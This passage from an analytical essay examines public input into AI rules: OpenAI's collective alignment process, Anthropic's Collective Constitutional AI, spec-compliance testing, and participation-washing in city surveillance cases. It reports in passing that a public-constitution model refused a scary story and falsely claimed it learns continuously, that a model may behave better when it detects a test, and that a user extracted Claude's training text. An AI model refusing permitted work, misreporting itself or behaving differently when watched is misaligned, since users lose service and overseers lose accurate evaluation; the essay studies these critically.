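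Macron's promise was partly at fault, because a president cannot stop parliament from amending a bill and many of the proposals were too general to pass without further drafting. If he had promised a vote on each proposal by a set date and a written reason for every change, he could have kept his word even if he lost some of the votes. Members would also have had a list of changes to argue about, instead of having to work out for themselves what the ministries had done.

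### OpenAI's Democratic Inputs grants

AI companies began experimenting with public input three years after the French convention finished. In May 2023 OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 each to teams that would test democratic ways of deciding how AI should behave. It said from the start that the results would not bind it. Nearly 1,000 teams applied. The winners included vTaiwan, working with the think tank Chatham House, and a team with Andrew Konya, who argued the same year that humanity should choose the aims of very powerful systems. Other winners tried video discussions, ways of mapping people's values, and methods from social choice theory.

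OpenAI also ran a pilot with the Collective Intelligence Project in June 2023. *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* (Andresen, 2023) reports that the pilot produced a list of the AI risks that most concerned the American public. The list was meant to inform OpenAI's model tests and release criteria. The project's founders thought the public should name its worries and experts should design the tests, because people outside the field can't be expected to know what can be measured. To show that it had used the list, OpenAI would have had to publish which tests or release criteria it then changed.

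In January 2024 OpenAI reported that the ten teams had found that participants' views could change from day to day, that recruiting people across the digital divide was difficult, and that a single result could hide the variety of opinion. It also announced a permanent team, Collective Alignment, to continue the work. In February 2025 OpenAI said that its pilot studies with around 1,000 people had informed some changes to the Model Spec.

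The team and its aim continued after the grants ended, but much of the method did not. Several of the funded projects had people discuss a question together or draft a policy. In the exercise that OpenAI published in August 2025, participants worked alone and never saw the rules they were meant to help improve.

### Collective alignment: how rankings became proposed rules

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how the company went from about 1,000 people's opinions to a revised text. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, and all could read English. The process worked like this:

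1. OpenAI chose requests on which people might reasonably disagree about the best answer. It prepared four answers to each, three of them written to reflect different points of view and one from its model GPT-4o.
2. Participants ranked the answers and gave their reasons, which later became the CoVal dataset.
3. A reasoning model, which OpenAI calls the Model Spec Ranker, read the Model Spec and ranked the same answers according to it.
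4. Where the two rankings differed most, OpenAI looked for a change to the text that would bring them closer. In one version of this step, a model proposed changes, and the company kept those that made the ranker agree more often with participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model judged whether participants' written explanations supported them.
5. OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which proposals to adopt.

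Participants and the ranker agreed about 80% of the time on average. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. If the 80% refers to pairs of answers, random guessing would give 50% agreement, and a typical participant would have disagreed with the ranker on about one of the six pairs in each set of four answers.

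OpenAI summarised this as people largely agreeing with the Model Spec. The figure is weaker evidence for that than it appears, because the ranker had learned from human preferences during its training and might have agreed with people without being given the Model Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that this training probably affected how the ranker interpreted the text. OpenAI could easily test this by running the ranker again with no document, or with one that says the opposite on a few points. If agreement were still 78%, the Model Spec would account for only two points of the original figure. Even a perfect score would only measure agreement with rules that OpenAI had already written.

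The automated version of step four has a similar weakness. The same ranker identified the disagreements and judged whether a new sentence fixed them, so a proposal could succeed because it suited how that model interprets text. OpenAI says the results could change with a different model. The researcher's version picked up requests the automated one missed, such as for the model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, but a researcher cannot read a million people's answers.

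The most important limit is that OpenAI never showed the final proposals to participants. It had to infer a general rule from their reactions to particular answers, and people can rank an answer first for many reasons. Someone who preferred a rousing campaign speech to a cautious summary may have wanted the model to write political speeches, or may just have found the summary dull. OpenAI could have sent each proposed sentence back to the people whose rankings had prompted it and asked whether it matched what they meant. Checking a dozen sentences would have taken each person a few minutes.

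OpenAI acknowledges other limits. It chose the requests itself, the sample was small compared with the world's population, and participants judged each answer without weighing one principle against another. For example, they could support erotica without having to consider children's safety. The company also worries that its rules may not have enough legitimacy because the process has so many automated parts, which people find hard to interpret. It says the criteria in CoVal represent the participants' views, not its own.

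### What happened to the disputed rules

OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a secondary account, reports that OpenAI adopted a clarification on political content for broad audiences. OpenAI rejected more tailored political content and postponed erotica for consenting adults, although many participants had supported both. LLMBase, another secondary account, gives the same outcomes. The Model Spec confirms them and shows how small the adopted change was.

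OpenAI's February version (2025) already let the model write political arguments for a general audience, even for or against a named politician or party. One of its examples had the model write a speech for a candidate. The October version (OpenAI, 2025) allows political content on any subject for "an unspecified or broad audience" and keeps the same example. The old wording that OwnYourAI quotes lacks the clause about specific politicians, which makes the change look larger than it is between these two versions. OpenAI issued other versions in between, and the clause may appear in some but not others.

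| Subject | February 2025 | October 2025 | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political content for a broad audience | Allowed | Allowed, in clearer words | Already in place, with new wording |
| Political content tailored to a person or group | Barred | Barred | Rejected |
| Erotica | Barred outside certain contexts, but OpenAI is "exploring" it | The same | Deferred |
| Criticism of pseudoscience | No example | A new example allows criticism of "conversion therapy" | Possibly adopted |

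The new example on conversion therapy fits one of the gaps the survey found, which suggests a connection but does not prove one. The October version has many other changes that an outsider might wrongly credit to the public. In the February version, for instance, the model simply refuses to write a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor. In the October version, it refuses but offers to help with a letter that does not target the neighbour. Similar offers appear in examples about song lyrics, private data and discriminatory advertisements. These offers probably come from OpenAI's separate work on more helpful refusals, which the company mentions in its account of the survey.

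The erotica rule's authority also changed, which isn't visible from the wording alone. In February it was a "platform" rule, which nobody outside OpenAI could override. By October OpenAI had split that level into "root" and "system" rules. The political rule became a root rule, which applies everywhere, and the erotica rule became a system rule, which OpenAI can relax for particular products or users through its own instructions to the model.

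OpenAI then changed its mind about erotica twice. In October 2025 it said it would allow erotic content for adults in ChatGPT, and its chief executive defended the decision against critics (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*, 2025). The Model Spec released later that month kept the restriction. In March 2026 the company shelved the plan indefinitely after delaying it twice and facing objections from staff, advisers and investors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). OpenAI wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026). Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that there was still no launch date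 in September 2026.

If OpenAI had launched the feature, it could have presented it as a response to the survey. The evidence for that would have been poor, because the February version of the Model Spec already said that many users and developers had asked for a "grown-up mode" after the first version came out in May 2024. The people who changed the outcome in March 2026 were OpenAI employees, advisers and investors.

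In March 2026 OpenAI said that it was still investing in collective alignment. It has since rewritten much of its Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, reorganises the guidance around five values. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. Anyone tracking which public input was adopted would still need to compare the rules on political content and erotica line by line, because a reorganisation can drop a rule without changing the document's general outlook.

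### When a sponsor should say no

OpenAI had reasons to filter what it heard. Participants judged one answer at a time, but some harms appear only when a model gives the same kind of answer to millions of people. A letter that persuades one voter by appealing to his worries about his daughters may seem harmless, but sending such letters to every voter could distort an election. Survey participants didn't have to consider that. The reviewers also considered whether the model could reliably tell what a user intended, whether a change would conflict with safety policy, and what the company was already planning.

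This argument applies to public bodies too. The 60 residents on the city's panel may recommend something that breaks privacy law, or two things that cannot both be done. They also don't speak for everyone the chatbot will affect. The city would be neglecting its job if it adopted every recommendation without reviewing it.

But a sponsor can use the same words to reject a recommendation it finds inconvenient. The best test is whether it applies its reason to its own plans. If the city refuses to send every doubtful case to a caseworker because it can't afford the extra staff, then spends the same amount on giving the chatbot a voice, which nobody requested, cost was at most part of the reason. A reason is also more believable if the sponsor gave it before knowing the result, and if outsiders can check it.

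OpenAI's refusal of tailored political persuasion does fairly well. The Model Spec illustrates the danger with a father of two who asks the model to change his mind about a candidate. If the model tailored its arguments to him, anyone could get propaganda aimed at fathers like him by pretending to be one. This reason appeared in the February version, six months before OpenAI published the survey. It is specific enough to argue with, and following it means turning away users who want the service. Outsiders could test OpenAI's consistency by checking whether it is equally careful with persuasion that brings in money, such as tailored advertising.

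The decision on erotica is harder to defend as a reasoned deferral. According to OwnYourAI, OpenAI said in August 2025 that it needed more research and product work before it could allow erotica responsibly. Within two months it announced the feature, and five months after that it wanted research again. OpenAI had not said what the research needed to show, or by when, so outsiders could not tell whether the evidence or only the company's priorities had changed. Each decision may still have been sensible at the time, and the staff and advisers who objected may well have been right.

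OpenAI also says that it is less likely to adopt public proposals about rules higher in its hierarchy. This is reasonable for a rule against helping to build biological weapons, but it also gives the public the least influence over the rules that no user or developer can override. A sponsor with such a policy should state it in the mandate, where people can read it before deciding whether to take part.

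## From written rules to how the system behaves

If the city's contractor copies the residents' sentence about caseworkers into the chatbot's instructions, uptake is complete, but only a test can show whether the chatbot offers claimants a caseworker. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 exercise in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project trained a model on a set of public rules. The researchers published the votes so that others could check the work.

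### How 1,127 statements became 75 principles

A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region. Participants also had to say that they had discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and read news about it in the past four months. The researchers added this screen because pilots without it drew spam. They expected it to introduce little bias, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023, but the screen required much more than having heard of ChatGPT. The sample therefore represents Americans interested in AI better than Americans in general.

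Participants voted on statements in a modified version of Polis, which required them to cast 30 votes before adding a statement. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 per person. (The paper reports 34 per person, but that is the average number of votes per statement.) Participants did not discuss the statements with each other or see examples of a model's answers, and Huang and colleagues suggest both as improvements.

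Moderation left 275 statements, about a quarter of the total. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful or unintelligible statements, and statements they considered irrelevant. They counted as irrelevant some requests that training on a constitution could not fulfil, such as "The AI should report illegal activity" and a request for knowledge of current events. That was technically fair in 2023, since a chatbot that only writes text cannot contact the police. But these participants were asking for something from the product, and its designers could have answered them. A convener should publish such requests and pass them on to the designers, especially since later models can search the web and act in a browser.

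The researchers then decided, without public input, how many statements to keep. Anthropic's constitution had 58 principles, which they broke down into 95 distinct ideas. They took the public statements with the highest group-aware consensus until they also had 95 ideas, partly to make the two texts comparable and partly because a text of similar length was less likely to disrupt training.

The cut-off was a score of 0.723. Polis had found two opinion groups, so a statement needed about 85% support in each to reach it. The median statement scored 0.70, or about 84% in each group. The 275 statements received an average of at most 139 votes each, or about 70 per group if the groups were equal in size. That gives a margin of error of roughly eight percentage points, so chance probably decided whether many statements near the cut-off became rules.

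The cut-off also removed two opposing statements, one putting the common good above individual rights and the other putting individual liberty above collective welfare, because neither had enough support in both groups. The remaining rules include choosing the response that "has the most good qualities" and the one that "is most acceptable".

The researchers then merged similar statements and reworded them into 75 principles. The AI judge in Anthropic's training chooses between two answers, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." This was a small change for most statements, but it weakened absolute rules. Participants had voted on a statement that the AI should "never" give information unless very confident in it. The judge instead had to choose the answer "least likely" to do so, and if both answers were overconfident, it still had to choose one.

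Merging duplicate principles changed how much each idea counted. The training method picks a principle at random for each comparison, so an idea that appears six times gets about six times the weight. The researchers merged duplicates in the public text to avoid this, but Anthropic's own constitution kept its repetitions, including six uses of the word "harmless". In the public version, a principle that appears once is used in about one comparison in 75.

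### Two models with different constitutions

Anthropic trained one model on the public constitution and another on its own constitution. Everything else was the same, including the earlier training data, the requests used in training, the number of training steps and the random seed. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* includes both texts in full and estimates that they share about half of their concepts and values. The public text emphasizes objectivity and accessibility for disabled people more than Anthropic's does, and it more often describes what a model should do than what it should avoid.

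Some of the overlap came from Anthropic. The researchers started the vote with 21 seed statements, seven of which they based on the company's constitution. At least five of those seven reappear in the public constitution in similar words, including the rules against threatening users and endorsing torture. Huang and colleagues think the seeds made little difference among 275 statements. Participants did vote for the statements based on Anthropic's constitution, but a measure of how far the public independently agreed with the company should exclude them.

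| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, by human raters | 6 ± 9.1 | 8 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, by human raters | 0 ± 8.9 | 22 ± 8.9 |
| Social bias (BBQ) | Lower on all nine dimensions | Higher on all nine dimensions |
| Match with US political opinion (OpinionQA) | 2–3 points lower for every group | 2–3 points higher for every group |

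The scores from human raters use Elo, the rating scale for chess players. A 22-point lead means winning about 53% of comparisons (1 / (1 + 10^(−22/400)) ≈ 0.53). The researchers call this row harmlessness in the paper's text but "harmfulness" in the table, which would reverse the result. The text is probably right, because they describe using raters' preferences to calculate win rates for "helpfulness" and "harmlessness". Confusingly, they also conclude from the same figures that people found Anthropic's version slightly more "helpful". If the row does measure harmlessness, the public version did slightly worse, by a margin the researchers call "only just statistically significant". In the abstract, they nevertheless describe the two models as equivalent.

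The bias test uses questions that can't be answered from the information given, such as which of two people is bad with computers when the text mentions only that one is older. A biased model picks the older person instead of replying that it can't tell. The public version did better on age, disability, gender identity, nationality, physical appearance, race, religion, sexual orientation and socioeconomic status. The researchers think that version's accessibility principle may explain the comparatively large improvement on disability.

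OpinionQA compares a model's answers to opinion poll questions with the answers of Americans whose politics range from "very conservative" to "very liberal". Both models matched liberals best, and the public version matched every group slightly less well than Anthropic's did, probably because it declined to give an opinion more often. A public can reasonably want a chatbot that doesn't give political opinions, so a low score does not mean that the model failed to follow the public's rules.

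### What the comparison does not establish

Since only the constitution differed, it is the most likely cause of the differences in behaviour. But Anthropic trained each version only once, and a second run with another random seed might have given different scores. The public version did better on all nine bias dimensions, which are linked because a model that had become more willing to answer "I can't tell" would improve on all of them at once. The probability of this result by chance is therefore higher than the roughly 0.2% it would be if each dimension were a separate coin toss.

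The experiment also compared two texts rather than two ways of writing them. The public constitution had more principles and fewer repetitions, and Anthropic's staff could have written a disability principle without asking anyone. To find out whether public involvement helped, the researchers would have needed a third model, trained on a staff-written text with the same format and number of ideas.

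Most importantly, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of whether either model followed its constitution. A lower bias score fits the public's principles, but none of the tests in the table measures whether a model asks for clarification, admits its flaws or respects personal boundaries. Two of the researchers wrote some requests to bring out differences between the models, and the team compared the answers. These answers are useful illustrations, but they cannot show how often the models differ in ordinary use.

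Some of the public version's answers also show how a model can follow a rule badly. Asked whether it could learn new things, it replied "Absolutely!" and said it was designed to learn continuously. The researchers link this to the principle of choosing the answer that "most indicates learning from mistakes and improvement." The model did not learn from its conversations, so the answer was misleading, even though several other principles required honesty. The same version refused to write a scary story about death, in line with the principle "Choose the response that is least scary." Participants probably did not mean for the model to refuse users who ask for scary stories.

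The Collective Intelligence Project, which convened the process, drew a more confident conclusion. In *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI*, it cites the model's lower bias and equal performance and adds, "We'd call this a success!" The work did show that a company could train a working model on rules from the public, but the evidence that the model followed those rules is much weaker.

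### What reached Claude

The model trained on the public constitution was an experiment, so its effect on the public depended on what Anthropic carried over to its products. *The Claude 3 Model Family*, Anthropic's description of the models it released in March 2024, reports that Anthropic added one principle to their constitution as a result of the exercise. The new principle, which came from three similar statements by participants, was that Claude should be understanding of people with disabilities and accessible to them. Anthropic had published most of the other principles in May 2023, before the vote.

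A coder would mark this principle as adopted, and there is good evidence that the exercise influenced Anthropic, because the company's earlier text had no close equivalent and Anthropic credits the exercise. But it is one of 75 principles. If about half were already in Anthropic's text in some form, the company added one of the remaining 37 or so. Anthropic had not promised to adopt any, and it may have had good reasons to reject "most worthwhile" as a training instruction. Outsiders cannot tell whether it did, because the model description includes no reasons for leaving the others out.

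Anthropic also credits the new principle with "lower model stereotype bias". The 2023 experiment can't support that claim, because it replaced the whole constitution at once. To test it, Anthropic would have to compare two versions of Claude 3, one with the principle and one without it.

In January 2026 Anthropic replaced the list with *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a long essay that explains the company's reasoning. The essay's guidance on helpfulness and avoiding harm does not mention disability. The closest passages list "Protection of vulnerable groups" among the values Claude should weigh and forbid it to help a business illegally discriminate against users. A ban on discrimination requires less than the public's principle did, because a chatbot could treat every claimant identically and still fail to explain a form in words that someone with a learning disability can understand.

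The new document calls for balance and honesty, which the public also wanted, but Anthropic could easily have arrived at those values on its own. The document also lets businesses that build on Claude switch off balanced answers to controversial questions, for example in a tool for practising debates.

The public had no visible role in writing the document. The preface to the web version, Askell and Carlsmith's *Claude's Constitution*, names Anthropic staff as the document's main authors and credits unnamed outside contributors and several Claude models. It does not mention a vote, survey or panel. Anthropic was also using the text before publishing it. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) recounts that the user Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce much of it in late 2025, and that Askell confirmed it was part of the model's training. Public comments on the published version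 could still influence later ones.

None of this proves that Claude has become less helpful to disabled people. A newer model may do well without a specific rule, and Anthropic says it also uses more detailed guidelines in training, some of which it may not publish widely.

### Why the text and the behaviour come apart

Some gaps between written rules and a system's behavior start with the wording. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares a model to a judge who has to apply general rules to unforeseen cases. Lawyers can argue in court about the right reading, and an appeal can correct the judge. But a model interprets a phrase such as "most acceptable" in thousands of training comparisons that no participant sees.

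Rules are harder to interpret when they conflict. One public principle favours answers that "go along with the flow of conversation and questions without filter", while another rejects advice on how to commit unlawful acts. The 2023 exercise did not rank the principles, so Huang and colleagues left such conflicts to the model. For example, neither the voters nor the researchers had chosen how it should answer a user who asks how to pick a neighbour's lock.

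The rest of the training can also outweigh a rule. Both models in the experiment learned from the same human feedback on helpfulness and the same set of harmful requests. If few of those requests involved disabled users, the disability principle rarely applied during training. The researchers suggest choosing requests to suit each constitution in future.

OpenAI acknowledges that training can accidentally teach behaviour that contradicts its Model Spec. It treats this as a serious bug and fixes either the behaviour or the text. Changing the text may be right if the rule is bad. But if the rule came from the public, OpenAI could remove the contradiction by deleting what people asked for, and a simple measure of how well the model follows the Spec would improve.

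Many of the remaining gaps arise after training. Lawfare notes that AI companies can rapidly change their system prompts, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, and that, unlike Anthropic, most do not publish them. The city's contractor could buy a model that follows its developer's rules perfectly and still override the residents' rule with one line in the system prompt about keeping answers short. Memory, filters and other product features also affect what users see. Askell and Carlsmith state that the constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, and that some specialised models do not fully fit it.

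### Measuring whether models follow their rules

In March 2026 OpenAI released Model Spec Evals, test scenarios meant to cover as many of the Model Spec's claims as possible with a few examples each. The company reports broad improvement over time and says a small part of it comes from judging older models by newer rules. The tests are useful for finding sections where a model does badly, but a few examples cannot give a reliable pass rate for any single rule.

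Outside researchers have found substantial gaps between developers' published rules and how their models behave. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models from six developers on more than 100 statements from those rules. Language models wrote the test requests and judged the answers, and the researchers argued that a model should at least comply when its own developer's model is the judge. They found compliance gaps of up to 20%.

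Conflicts between rules seem to account for part of the problem. For *Stress-Testing Model Specs* (2025), researchers gave 12 leading models requests that set one legitimate value against another. The models' answers diverged significantly in more than 70,000 cases. Where they disagreed strongly, all the OpenAI models tested broke the Model Spec 5 to 13 times as often as they did elsewhere. The requests were deliberately difficult, so the figures do not describe everyday use.

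General benchmarks can miss what a constitution changes. In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of Mistral-7B, a small open model, on different ten-principle constitutions. They derived one only from people's preferences between answers. For the other, they also used people's reasons for those preferences and their general statements about how AI should behave, which put more weight on safety and ethics. They then gave both models 100 requests designed to provoke harmful answers and sorted the responses by theme.

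| Measure | Preferences only | With reasons and values |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 62.1% | 62.4% |
| Accuracy on the bias test (BBQ) | 42.7% | 42.3% |
| Steered the user away from harm | 37% | 75% |
| Made harmful or violent suggestions | 37% | 11% |

The choice of constitution made little difference in the first two rows. The other two are more informative because they cover requests where the principles could affect the answers. The researchers sorted the responses themselves, and most responses had only one coder, so the exact percentages are less certain than the direction of the difference.

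### A before-and-after test

A city, regulator or legislature could require a sponsor to test each important rule that it attributes to the public. For the rule "Offer a caseworker before telling anyone that they do not qualify", the test would work like this:

1. Residents and caseworkers write 200 requests from people whose eligibility is doubtful. They write another 200 in which the answer is clear and a caseworker is unnecessary.
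2. An outside body publishes a few of the requests as examples and keeps the rest secret, so that the contractor cannot train the chatbot to pass.
3. The contractor provides the old chatbot and two new versions, identical except that only one has the residents' rule. The version without the rule is the control.
4. The outside body sends every request several times to each version, with the system prompt and features that claimants would get. Repetition matters because a model can answer the same request differently.
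5. People who do not know which version wrote an answer score it against the rule. At least two people score each answer, and some of them are residents from the panel.
6. The city publishes the pass mark before the test and all the results afterwards, including the failures.

An AI model can do most of the scoring if it agrees with the human scorers on a sample of answers. The model should not come from the company being tested.

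Suppose the city sets a pass mark of 90% for doubtful cases and gets these results:

| How often the chatbot offers a caseworker | Old chatbot | New, without the rule | New, with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful cases | 20% | 30% | 68% |
| Clear cases | 5% | 6% | 24% |

The mayor could announce a rise of 48 percentage points in doubtful cases. But the new model would have produced ten of those points anyway, so the rule's effect is

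with the rule − without the rule = 68% − 30% = 38 percentage points.

With 200 requests, the margin of error is about nine points, so the rule clearly changed the chatbot's behavior. With only 20, it would be about 29 points. Sending the same 20 requests ten times each would not solve this, because it would show little about how the chatbot behaves in other situations.

The chatbot still fails the test because it does not make the offer in 32% of doubtful cases. The rule has a large effect but poor adherence. A sponsor that reports only one of these can mislead people. For example, a rule that the model already followed would have full adherence and no effect.

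The rule also leads the chatbot to make unnecessary offers in clear cases. If it handles 200 doubtful and 1,000 clear cases a week, the rule adds 76 useful offers and 180 unnecessary ones, so claimants who need a caseworker might wait longer. The contractor should rewrite the instruction before launch, and residents should see both figures before they judge the new version.

The city can create the control easily, because the contractor only has to delete one sentence from the chatbot's instructions. Creating a control takes more work for an AI company that trains a rule into a model. The company can reduce this work by repeating only the last stage of training, as Anthropic did in 2023, or by testing several public rules in one pair of models. Testing rules together shows their combined effect but not the effect of each one. If the company will not train a control, the outside body can compare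 the change on requests that the rule affects with the change on requests that it does not. This is weaker evidence, because a new model may improve more on some subjects than on others.

Companies may also object that outsiders would learn their secrets, but the outside body needs only access to the versions and an assurance that they differ only in the rule, which an auditor can check. A harder problem is that a model may detect an artificial test and behave better than usual. Basing test requests on real conversations, with personal details removed, reduces that risk, as does checking a sample of answers after launch.

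The test cannot help if nobody knows how to apply the rule. OpenAI has a good standard for its own text. Apart from borderline cases, one reader should be able to write an answer that another reader recognises as clearly following or breaking the rule. A convener can check this before the sponsor adopts the rule by asking participants to score 20 sample answers. If they cannot agree on which answer has "the most good qualities", the convener should ask them to rewrite the rule.

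## Telling real influence from legitimacy-washing

Suppose the contractor rewrites the caseworker instruction, the chatbot passes its test, and the mayor announces that residents wrote the chatbot's rules. The test shows that the chatbot follows the caseworker rule, but not whether residents had any real influence over that rule or the others the mayor credits to them.

### What counts as legitimacy-washing

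A sponsor is legitimacy-washing if two conditions hold. Nothing that participants could realistically have said would have changed the decision, and the sponsor gives the consultation as a reason to accept that decision. If D(x) is the decision the sponsor makes after hearing input x, the first condition is

D(x) = D(y) for all realistic inputs x and y.

The word "realistic" matters because a sponsor can make its promise depend on a condition it knows will never be met, such as the 30% turnout Facebook required.

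If residents support a city's chatbot and the city then launches it, an outsider can't tell from that alone whether their support affected the decision. The city might have cancelled the chatbot had they objected, or it might have signed the contract months before consulting them. Evidence of influence has to come from elsewhere, such as the date of the contract or how the city responded on other occasions when residents disagreed with it.

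The definition applies to one decision at a time. Residents may have chosen the caseworker rule without having any say over whether to use a chatbot. The mayor can truthfully say that residents chose the rule, but would be legitimacy-washing if she said that they approved the chatbot. Her motives affect how much blame she deserves, but the claim misleads people even if she believes it.

| | Could input have changed the decision? | What the sponsor says |
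|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy-washing | No | Accept this, because we consulted the public |
| Honest failure | That was the plan, but something went wrong | The process did not work as we intended |
| Reasoned rejection | Yes | We considered this recommendation and refused it for this reason |
| Market research | Yes | Our users prefer this version |

Any of the last three can turn into legitimacy-washing, depending on what the sponsor says about it. If the city learns that its staff lost half the comments but keeps citing the consultation, it can no longer call this an honest failure. The contractor can ask claimants which greeting they prefer, but it should not present their answers as consent to the chatbot.

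Members of the Berkeley Police Accountability Board (2026), a civilian oversight body in California, made a similar distinction when they resigned. They wrote that it was "understandable" if the city did not always accept their advice, but they objected to repeated reversals, delays in getting information, and the rollback of policies the city had already agreed to.

### The charge of participation-washing

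The related term "participation-washing" is broader. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, used it to warn AI researchers about exploitative forms of involvement. These include unpaid work that improves AI systems, such as when web users identify photos to prove that they are human. Calling such people participants hides that they are working, often without having agreed to it. Sloane and colleagues want companies to ask for consent, offer alternatives and pay people for this work.

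Consultations can be empty even when nobody plans to deceive. Some cities require developers to hold a public workshop before they can get a building permit, so developers need the workshop whether or not they intend to listen. A law that makes AI companies consult the public could have the same effect if it required only proof that a meeting took place.

*Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) traces the problem to colonial rule. In the 1920s British administrators in Africa governed through local chiefs, which made colonial orders look like local decisions. Large American companies later brought office workers into product design, mainly to improve quality and cut costs. This sometimes produced better products but seldom gave the workers any power. Birhane and colleagues conclude that consultations run by private organisations cannot replace democratic politics, especially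 on major public concerns. Six of the seven authors worked at Google or DeepMind, so the criticism came largely from inside the industry.

*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Yang and colleagues, 2023) examines how much power participants usually get. The researchers reviewed 80 research papers on AI projects that reported using participatory methods and interviewed 12 people who had worked on such projects.

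| What participants could do | Projects, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Help shape the user interface | 80 |
| Take part more than once | 18 |
| Help shape the system's purpose and scope | 8 |
| Influence the model itself, such as its features or decision thresholds | 8 |
| Stay involved throughout the project (community members) | 3 |
| Rule out using AI | 0 |

In 74 of the projects, the leaders chose who took part. One interviewee from industry described recruitment as "just talk to some of your friends". Another felt "a little jaded" about whether companies would change course because of what participants wanted.

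The zero in the last row is partly a result of how Delgado and colleagues found the papers. They looked for studies describing the design of an AI system, so they would probably have missed any project in which participants persuaded the team to build nothing. The other rows are stronger evidence that participants usually comment on details after someone else has made the main decisions. This makes most of the projects consultative, but it doesn't make them legitimacy-washing, because a team that openly asks people only to improve a screen layout isn't misleading anyone.

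### Allegheny County: professionals in place of families

*Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (Pandey and Saxena, 2026) examines what happens to public input when governments use AI on people who cannot opt out. Pandey and Saxena read 22 documents, including contracts, evaluations, ordinances and minutes, on three American systems. They noted who spoke in each document, how it described public input and the reasons for decisions, where it placed the public's views, and what it left out.

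Their first case is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which a Pennsylvania county has used since August 2016. When someone reports suspected child abuse or neglect to the county's hotline, the tool scores the family's risk. In its information sheet, the county says community engagement was a priority and cites "six project-specific meetings", three of them held early on with "key external stakeholders". An evaluation of the process lists the outside stakeholders as agency staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. Pandey and Saxena found nothing in the documents to show that families whose data the tool uses took part.

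Caseworkers and judges know a great deal about child welfare, but their interests differ from those of a parent under investigation. The survey by Delgado and colleagues found similar substitutions elsewhere, with teachers playing children in one project and actors playing patients in another.

At the county's community meetings, presenters explained that the tool would use only data the county already had. In separate research, affected families raised a more basic objection, that the tool treats poverty as a sign of bad parenting. According to Pandey and Saxena, no official document lists this objection as one the county considered and accepted or rejected. The ethics review focused on accuracy and found it "hard to conceive of an ethical argument against" using the most accurate instrument, which addresses parents' concerns about wrong scores but not the objection that the county shouldn't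 be scoring families at all.

### Detroit: objections heard and outvoted

Detroit's police added facial recognition to Project Green Light, a network of cameras at businesses, under a 2017 contract that Pandey and Saxena say the city signed without public input. Civil rights groups then spent years arguing against the technology at public meetings. In September 2020, before the city council voted on extending the contract, the organiser Tawana Petty told members that the police were using racially biased software on Black residents while "predominately white cities" were banning it. Councilmember James Tate replied, in effect, that crime victims wanted the police to have every available tool, and the council extended the contract.

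The council could have refused the extension, so outvoting Petty was not in itself legitimacy-washing. It would be legitimacy-washing if members had already made up their minds and then cited the hearing as public support. Pandey and Saxena instead argue that Petty had described a racial injustice, and that the council treated it as one preference to weigh against another.

They also say the Detroit process "produced no change", which seems too strong. The police policy adopted in September 2019 limited facial recognition to still images in investigations of violent crimes and home invasions, while earlier rules had allowed some use on live video. Residents had protested in the months before. The opponents did not get the ban they wanted, but they may well have influenced the limits.

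In 2021 the council passed an ordinance that requires a public hearing and a council vote before the city acquires new surveillance technology. It includes an exception for "exigent circumstances", or emergencies. Petty objected that the police could define an emergency themselves, get approval in a closed session and keep extending it. Oakland's ordinance has an emergency exception too, so having one is weak evidence of whether residents have real power. It matters more who decides that there is an emergency, how soon the exception expires, and who reviews it afterwards.

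### Oakland: advice that the council must consider

Oakland, California, went further than either of the other governments. In 2013 the city planned to connect more than 700 cameras, licence-plate readers and other sensors in one surveillance centre. After protests, the council limited the centre to the port and airport, and in January 2016 it created a permanent Privacy Advisory Commission with nine members. Under the city's surveillance ordinance, the council must consider the commission's recommendation and find that the benefits outweigh the costs before it approves a technology. Departments must also report every year on how they use each technology.

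The Oaklandside's *Lauded as a national model* (2021) supports the claim that the commission had real influence. The commission drafted a policy requiring police to get a warrant before using devices that imitate phone towers to track people, and the council adopted it. The commission also uncovered a little-known agreement with the federal immigration agency, and the council ended that agreement. In 2019 the city banned facial recognition.

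The same article shows how the police could weaken the commission by withholding information. Brian Hofer, its chair, had been asking since 2019 for records on licence-plate readers. The police told him to file a public records request, then did not hand over everything he asked for. They admitted keeping scans for two years, although their own policy set a six-month limit, and doing no audits for 2016 to 2018. In February 2021 the commission recommended suspending the readers for two years. A council committee instead ordered the police to produce the documents. The police produced only some of them, and Hofer sued the city.

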